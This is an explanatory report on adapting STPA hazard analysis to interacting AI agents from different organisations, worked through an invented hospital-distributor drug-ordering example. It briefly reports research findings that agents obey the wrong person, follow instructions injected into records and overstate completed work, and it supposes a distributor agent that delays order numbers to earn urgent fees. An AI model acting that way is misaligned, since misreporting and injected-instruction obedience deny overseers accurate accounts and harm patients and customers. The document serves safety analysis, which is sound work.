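Darius and colleagues cite evidence for some of these steps separately. It includes research in which agents on a smart grid communicated 30 to 40% less while keeping the voltage at least as stable. They also cite a 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian households, and a 2003 blackout in Italy in which power and communication failures made each other worse. But none of these cases includes the whole sequence, and the researchers don't estimate how likely that sequence is.

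The process diagrams show how a group's behaviour changes over time, which an STPA control structure does not. They are less useful for deciding what to forbid. STPA requires the analyst to name an action, the context that makes it unsafe, and a constraint, but the fifth step in the diagrams, which Darius and colleagues call a "collapse of cooperative order", is not an action that any single controller takes.

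Suppose two companies each control 20,000 home batteries that charge at 5 kilowatts apiece, for a total of 100 megawatts per company. The local grid can cope with a sudden increase of 150 megawatts, so either company can safely start all its batteries at once. The unsafe combination of control actions is both companies doing so in the same minute, which raises demand by 200 megawatts. In one loss scenario, both companies' agents receive a false signal that there is surplus power.

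A suitable constraint is that neither agent may start more than 75 megawatts of charging in any one minute. This limit works whether the signal is false, misread or genuine, and nobody has to decipher the agents' private language. If a third company joined, the limit would have to fall to 50 megawatts, so someone has to know how many companies there are.

STPA provides the constraint, and Reid and colleagues' tiers help establish who could enforce it. The grid operator could make the limit a condition of connection, which puts the batteries in the second tier. Without such an operator, each company could limit only its own batteries and would have to guess how many others might start at the same time.

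### Is the analysis compulsory?

It is an open question whether any law or standard in force in late 2026 requires a company to analyse how its agents interact with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues leave this question to lawyers and regulators. They note that many regulations rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to agents. A law might therefore require the analysis without mentioning AI agents, for example through a general duty to manage foreseeable risks.

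Reid and colleagues cite one standard, AIUC-1, that requires companies to log the sequence of actions by which their agents produced a result. Such a log would help investigators after an accident, but it does not replace looking for hazards in advance. Reid and colleagues also suggest that organisations share tamper-evident logs with each other, extending the standard's treatment of different parties within one organisation.

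Companies can also create a duty by contract. A marketplace could refuse to admit any agent whose owner had not taken part in joint tests, even if the law did not require them. An open environment has no marketplace to set that condition.

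## An adapted STPA, worked through for two companies' agents

A company can analyse how its agent might interact with someone else's even if no law or marketplace requires it. The following example is invented, including the figures. A hospital uses an AI agent to buy medicines, and a distributor uses one to manage its stock. The agents run on models from different developers.

The hospital uses 8 doses of an antibiotic a day and has 40 on the morning of day 1, enough for five days. Deliveries take three days, and the distributor accepts orders until midnight. If the hospital orders on day *d*, it needs 8 doses a day until the end of day *d* + 3, so its shortage is

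8 × (*d* + 3) − 40

An order on day 2 leaves no shortage, and an order on day 3 leaves a shortage of 8. The hospital therefore has to order by the end of day 2.

That evening, with 24 doses left, its agent asks whether the distributor can supply 40 more. The distributor's agent replies "availability confirmed". The hospital's agent treats this as an accepted order and records it as placed. But the distributor's agent has only put the doses on hold for 12 hours while it waits for a formal order. No order comes, so it releases them. On the evening of day 3, a pharmacist asks about the delivery, discovers the mistake and places an order. The doses arrive at the end of day 6, so the hospital has none for that day's patients.

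To find this hazard in advance, an analyst could use the four steps of STPA with some changes. Researchers have tried several of these changes separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Part of the analysis | What changes |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | The analyst includes losses to people outside both organisations |
| Control structure | The diagram shows shared resources and unintended links, and describes the counterpart by what it could do |
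| Unsafe control actions | The analyst also tabulates combinations of actions, including mismatched meanings |
| Loss scenarios | Each scenario explains how a combination arises and why neither side corrects it |
| Safety constraints | The analyst assigns each one to someone who can enforce it, and plans for the possibility that they don't |
| After the analysis | The hospital monitors its assumptions and knows which changes require a new analysis |

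### Losses outside the two organisations

The analyst first lists the hospital's own losses. A patient may miss a dose (L-1), or the hospital may pay for doses that expire before it can use them (L-2). The analyst then asks who else depends on the distributor's stock. If the distributor holds its last doses for a buyer that doesn't need them, a patient at another hospital may miss a dose (L-3).

These losses lead to three hazards:

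- The hospital's stock and accepted orders don't cover its needs until the next delivery could arrive (H-1, leading to L-1).
- The hospital has more doses in stock and on order than it can use before they expire (H-2, leading to L-2).
- The distributor holds doses that nobody will buy while another hospital is short (H-3, leading to L-3).

Including the other hospital in the analysis affects the choice of remedy. The purchasing agent could protect its own patients by reserving doses from three distributors and cancelling two of the reservations later, but this would cause a shortage that its owner never sees, as happens when the restaurant agents book five tables.

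### Shared stock and unintended links

To draw the control structure, the analyst needs information from several people. SafeSoS, a method that Baumgart developed in *Safety Analysis of Systems-of-Systems*, organises this information into three levels. In guidance for the University of York, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *2.4. Controlling interactions with other systems*, explain who can usually supply it:

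| Level | Contents | Usual source | What the hospital can fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Boundary, surroundings and typical uses | Stakeholders and developers | Most of it |
| Meso | How the systems connect and interact | System designers and safety engineers | Its own side, and the messages it can see |
| Micro | The details of a single system | That system's engineers | Its own agent only |

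The guidance uses the example of a quarry where driverless haulers work alongside machines with human operators, and engineers can describe each machine in detail. The hospital has to leave most of the distributor's micro level blank, but it can use the blanks to work out what to ask the distributor for.

The diagram places a pharmacist above the hospital's agent and a sales manager above the distributor's. The two agents exchange messages. The distributor's stock also belongs in the diagram as a shared resource, because other hospitals' agents can buy the same doses.

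For links that don't appear in any interface document, the analyst can use the types of hazard that Redmond (2007) distinguishes in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, a thesis on military systems:

| Type of hazard | Where it comes from | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Something passes over a defined connection | An order contains the wrong quantity |
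| Proximity | Something passes by another route | Enquiries change the distributor's forecast of demand |
| Resource | Systems share too little of something, or compete for it | Two hospitals want the last 40 doses |
| Reconfiguration | The arrangement of systems changes | A new agent takes over halfway through a purchase |
| Interoperability | The recipient interprets information differently from the sender | "Availability confirmed" |

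The proximity example could produce a feedback loop. Suppose the hospital's agent checks availability every hour, and the distributor's agent counts each check as a sign of demand, forecasts a shortage, and cuts its holds from 12 hours to two. The hospital's own checks would then leave it less time to order. The agents don't exchange messages about forecasts, so a diagram of their messages would omit the loop. A similar diagram would also have omitted the loop between trading programs in 2010.

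### What the counterpart could do

The distributor's brochure might promise that its agent "confirms and reserves stock automatically". An analyst who copied this into the diagram would miss the hazard, because the agent does reserve the doses, but only for 12 hours. It is safer to list what the counterpart could do to anything the hospital depends on. It could:

- leave a message unanswered, or answer late
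- promise the same doses to two hospitals
- release a hold without warning
- accept an order and later cancel or change it
- send a different quantity or strength
- write something that the hospital's agent treats as an instruction.

The hospital can write this list without knowing which model the distributor uses. Javed and colleagues recommend HAZOP guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect". Applying them to each message would produce most of the list. They are less helpful with "availability confirmed", because that message arrives on time and is true, so the analyst also has to ask what else a correct message could mean.

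A contract can shorten the list, but only if the hospital would find out about a breach in time. A promise to hold doses for 24 hours is of little use if the hospital discovers the distributor's breach only when the delivery fails to arrive.

### Combinations of actions and meanings

Each agent could use "availability confirmed" in either of two ways. If the hospital's agent treats the order as not yet placed, it sends a formal order for the same 40 doses.

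| | Distributor means "I have accepted your order" | Distributor means "I have the doses, so send an order" |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital understands "order accepted"** | 40 doses arrive | No doses arrive (H-1) |
| **Hospital understands "order still needed"** | 80 doses arrive (H-2) | 40 doses arrive |

The two mismatches are unsafe and cause opposite problems, although neither meaning is dangerous by itself. In the lower-left case, the hospital receives ten days' supply. If the doses keep for only a week after delivery, the hospital uses 56 doses and throws away 24.

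A hospital that tested its agent against a copy of the same agent would probably see only the two safe cases, because both copies would tend to use the phrase the same way.

A second table covers the order and the hold:

| | Hold still in place | Hold over, doses unsold | Hold over, doses sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital orders on day 2** | Doses arrive in time | Doses arrive in time | H-1, unless another supplier can deliver in time |
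| **Hospital orders on day 3** | 8 doses short | 8 doses short | At least 8 doses short |
| **Hospital never orders** | H-1 and possibly H-3 | H-1 | H-1 |

The table shows that a longer hold would protect the hospital only if other buyers would otherwise take the doses. A timely order matters in every column, so the hospital should first make sure its agent orders on time.

### Why nobody corrects the mistake

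The phrase explains how the hospital's record became wrong, but a loss scenario also has to explain why it stayed wrong for a day. Here, the lack of further messages is consistent with each side's process model. The hospital's software displays the order as placed and doesn't require an order number, so the pharmacist has no reason to check when none arrives. The distributor's agent receives nothing more from the hospital, which is normal because many buyers ask about stock and then decide not to order.

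The same hazard could arise without any misunderstanding. Suppose the hospital's agent does send a formal order, but the distributor's website returns an error. The agent can't tell whether the distributor recorded the order before the error. If it resends the order, the hospital may receive 80 doses, and if it doesn't, the hospital may receive none.

In another scenario, the hospital's agent was at first right to assume that an enquiry would place an order, because the distributor's agent treated every enquiry as one. After six months, without telling its customers, the distributor installed a new version that waits for a formal order. The hospital's earlier successes would have made its agent look safer than it was after the change.

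### Who can enforce each constraint

The constraints that follow from these scenarios belong to different organisations. The available constraints depend partly on the governance tiers of Reid and colleagues, because only some purchases go through a marketplace with its own rules.

| Constraint | Who can enforce it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's records must not show an order as placed until an order number and delivery date arrive | The hospital, in software outside the model | The hospital has no protection from the misunderstanding |
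| A pharmacist must learn within an hour if either is missing | The hospital | The hospital finds out too late to order in time |
| The distributor must warn a buyer before it ends a hold | The distributor | The hospital plans as if holds did not exist |
| Both agents must reserve the word "accepted" for binding orders | The two organisations by contract, or a marketplace | The hospital relies on the order number |
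| Buyers must not keep reservations they don't need | The distributor or a marketplace | Other hospitals remain exposed |

The first two constraints would have been enough here. The pharmacist would have learned of the problem on the evening of day 2 and could have ordered before midnight.

The hospital could also have its agent start buying when 32 doses remain instead of 24. In the example, it would then start a day earlier, on the evening of day 1, and a pharmacist who discovers the mistake 24 hours later would still have time to order. The hospital would have to keep 8 more doses in stock, but the extra day helps with any short delay and doesn't depend on the distributor.

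Constraints can conflict. Suppose the hospital forbids a second order while one is open, but also requires its agent to reorder if no order number arrives within an hour. If the first order is open but its number is late, the agent can't obey both rules. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) proposes using formal models, which describe a system in precise logic, to check whether the constraints and assumptions in an STPA are consistent, and then using simulation to search for concrete loss scenarios. The paper illustrates the approach with a car's door locks, a much simpler system than two language-model agents.

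### What to monitor and when to start again

The analysis is only as good as its assumptions. The *STPA Handbook* has a chapter on finding leading indicators, which are early signs of increasing risk. For the hospital, these could include:

| Assumption | Sign that it may no longer be true |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses about 8 doses a day | It uses more than 8 on two consecutive days |
| Deliveries take three days | A delivery arrives on the fourth day |
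| An order number means that the distributor will deliver | An order has a number but no dispatch notice by the next morning |
| The distributor's agent behaves as it did during testing | Its replies use new wording, or its holds become shorter |

Some changes should prompt a new analysis even without a warning sign. Examples are a new model in either agent, permission for the hospital's agent to cancel orders, a second distributor, and a medicine with a much shorter shelf life. The hospital will know about its own changes, and it can ask the distributor to agree to give notice of updates.

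Without such an agreement, the hospital could send the same test enquiries every week and compare the replies. But if the distributor counts enquiries as demand, the tests would affect the forecast. To avoid this, the hospital would need to use a test account or ask about a product that is never scarce.

### Adding simulation

Analysis on paper usually examines a few situations in detail, while a simulation can run the purchase thousands of times with different delays and misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment because an agent's decisions depend on earlier messages and events, which single prompts can't reproduce. The real agents run in a virtual environment that supplies everything else, such as stock levels and delivery times.

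Research on this approach began before language-model agents. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, used machine learning to extract possible causes of accidents from simulations of a military system. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008), in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, describe the full method:

1. Engineers model each vehicle or unit as an agent and list the accidents that concern them.
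2. They list deviations from normal operation, such as an aircraft losing its radio.
3. They run the model with different combinations of deviations, leaving out combinations that are too unlikely.
4. A learning program looks for rules that connect deviations with accidents, for example that a lost radio on one aircraft leads to a collision with another.
5. For an interesting accident, a tracing program works backwards through the events that caused it.

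The hospital could use the guide words to generate the deviations. Suppose it now starts buying at 32 doses, and the order itself goes through correctly. A late delivery and higher demand would have these effects:

| What goes wrong | Days until delivery | Doses needed | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| Delivery is a day late | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Use rises to 10 doses a day | 3 | 30 | 0 |
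| Both | 4 | 40 | 8 |

Testing one deviation at a time would not reveal a shortage. This case is simple enough to calculate by hand, but a simulation is more useful when there are dozens of deviations and the agents react to them.

Alexander and colleagues leave out a combination of events if its calculated probability is below a cut-off, which they take from the nuclear industry. This saves time but can exclude events that share a common cause. Suppose deliveries are late for 1 order in 20, demand rises for 1 in 10, a pharmacist misses an alert for 1 in 10, and the agent misreads a confirmation for 1 in 50. If these events are independent, all four coincide in 1 order in 100,000, so a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would leave that combination out.

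But an outbreak of disease could raise demand, delay drivers and keep pharmacists at home at the same time. If an outbreak affects 1 order in 100 and causes all three problems, the four events coincide once in 5,000 orders, which is above the cut-off. The figure for misreading is also only a guess.

Simulation can also reveal when systems disagree about the current situation. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat studied the quarry's haulers in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*. The haulers normally receive orders from a central server, but a person can take over one by remote control and later hand it back. The researchers applied STPA to a simplified version of this process and found 15 unsafe control actions.

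The researchers then modelled the states of the server, the remote control and the hauler as Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move from one state to the next. In some simulations, the hauler had markers for both autonomous and remote control at once. A hauler can't actually be in both states, but the result pointed to a real danger. If an operator hands back control and immediately requests it again, delayed commands can cross and leave the hauler in the wrong state.

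Baumgart and colleagues conclude that STPA missed this because it examines one action at a time. One could reply that STPA's last step includes checking for wrong process models, so a more thorough analysis might have found the problem. The researchers also had difficulty showing that their combined model was correct, and expected it to become very complex with more machines.

If the hospital's simulated distributor treats every enquiry as an order, the hospital's agent will always appear to succeed. The hospital should therefore run the simulation with each plausible meaning of the distributor's replies.

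Alexander and colleagues claim only that their method is worthwhile if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also produces some unrealistic ones. They found hazards they call interesting in two case studies, one of them hypothetical, but had not yet used the method in a real development project. They warn that a detailed simulation with attractive animation may persuade engineers that a system is safe because it shows no accident. A plausible explanation from the tracing program may also discourage engineers from looking for another.

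### Evidence from combined hazards

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested whether combined hazards cause failures that separate tests miss. It used 618 tasks, such as changing a user's password, in a simulated set of everyday apps. Agents attempted each task with no added hazard, then with each suitable hazard separately, then with all of them together. The instructions and the correct result stayed the same.

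The table shows the average share of previous successes that each hazard cost the 16 models. The hospital examples are invented.

| Hazard | Successes lost | A similar problem at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task | 42.2% | A salesperson asks the agent to double the order |
| A tool returns an error that does not reveal whether an action took effect | 21.8% | The order form fails after the agent submits it |
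| A message asks for a change in an app outside the task | 19.3% | A supplier asks the agent to edit the pharmacy's calendar |
| Text in a record instructs the agent to do something unrelated | 9.7% | A product description tells the agent to email the stock list |

With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, a loss of 38.2 percentage points. The losses from each hazard alone add up to 67.3 points, so the hazards often spoiled the same tasks. But 18.9% of the failure modes in the combined runs did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Failure modes include obeying the wrong person and claiming success on an unfinished task.

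Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound because they could not always observe the underlying outcome directly. Chance may also contribute to the figure. If an agent makes a certain mistake in half of all runs, whether or not other hazards are present, the mistake will be missing from a single comparison run half the time, even if the hazards do not interact.

None of the hazards was another AI agent, and Lia and Dipta leave requests from other agents to future work. The result supports testing hazards in combination, but it doesn't show how often two companies' agents would cause new failures together.

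Some of the findings are still relevant to the hospital. Agents mishandled the unclear error in about half of the runs where it was the only hazard, and 41% of the mishandled runs had a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. Agents claimed to have done more than they had in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with all of them. The hospital's software should therefore require an order number from the distributor rather than rely on its own agent's report that the order was placed.

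### Too many combinations

Even this small example could become unmanageable, because two agents with three actions each give 64 combinations before the analyst considers timing or meaning. The analyst can reduce these by tracking only three facts: whether the hospital's records show an order, whether the distributor has one, and whether the doses are on hold. This leaves eight possible states, and in four of them the two organisations disagree about whether an order exists.

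*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing such work between two computer methods. The first searches a formal model exhaustively for behaviour that leads to an unsafe state. The second simulates that behaviour in more detail to assess the risk. For the hospital, the first method could find every sequence of modelled messages that leaves the two records inconsistent.

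However, the search is exhaustive only for messages in the model, and agents that use ordinary language can produce an unlimited number of other messages. A reply such as "confirmed, subject to allocation" fits neither meaning in the earlier table. The hospital needs only one fact from the reply, so it can treat any reply without an order number as "no order". Such a simplification would not be enough for agents that negotiate price, delivery date and substitute medicines at the same time. Each new term could change the meaning of the others, and the analyst would have to decide which differences between messages matter.

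### Agents that adapt

An update or learning from experience may change an agent's behaviour after the analysis. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) considers systems that change themselves while running. It describes existing methods that identify possible causes of hazards during design, then check during operation whether the system has become vulnerable to them. It argues that the analysis should cover the whole system, including the part that makes the changes.

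The hospital can do this for its own agent. For the distributor's agent, the hospital can monitor the results and use constraints that do not depend on how that agent works. Waiting for an order number, for example, prevents the original mistake even if the distributor shortens its holds or changes models.

Monitoring is less effective if the counterpart adapts to the hospital's safeguards. If the distributor's agent learns that the hospital pays extra for urgent delivery whenever an order number arrives late, it might delay the numbers more often, without breaking any agreement. The hospital would see only a gradual increase in late numbers, which could also have an innocent cause, such as a busy season. If the hospital's agent adapts too, for example by ordering earlier, both agents may change again before an analyst finishes examining the first change.

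### Counterparts nobody knows in advance

For an unknown seller, the hospital can list effects instead of actions, as the fire service could for the power company's drone. These effects include whether and when doses arrive and how much money leaves the hospital's account. The hospital can then limit what its agent may do with any seller it hasn't approved. For example, the agent might be free to ask for prices but need a pharmacist's permission to buy.

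This reply is weakest during a national shortage, when all the approved distributors may run out and the only available doses may come from a company the hospital has never used. Waiting for a pharmacist to investigate the company could leave patients without treatment, but buying immediately would remove the safeguard.

The list of effects may also be incomplete. An unknown seller could deliver 40 doses on time and at the agreed price after storing them at a temperature that made them useless. That delivery would count as safe in every table in this example, because none includes the condition of the medicine.
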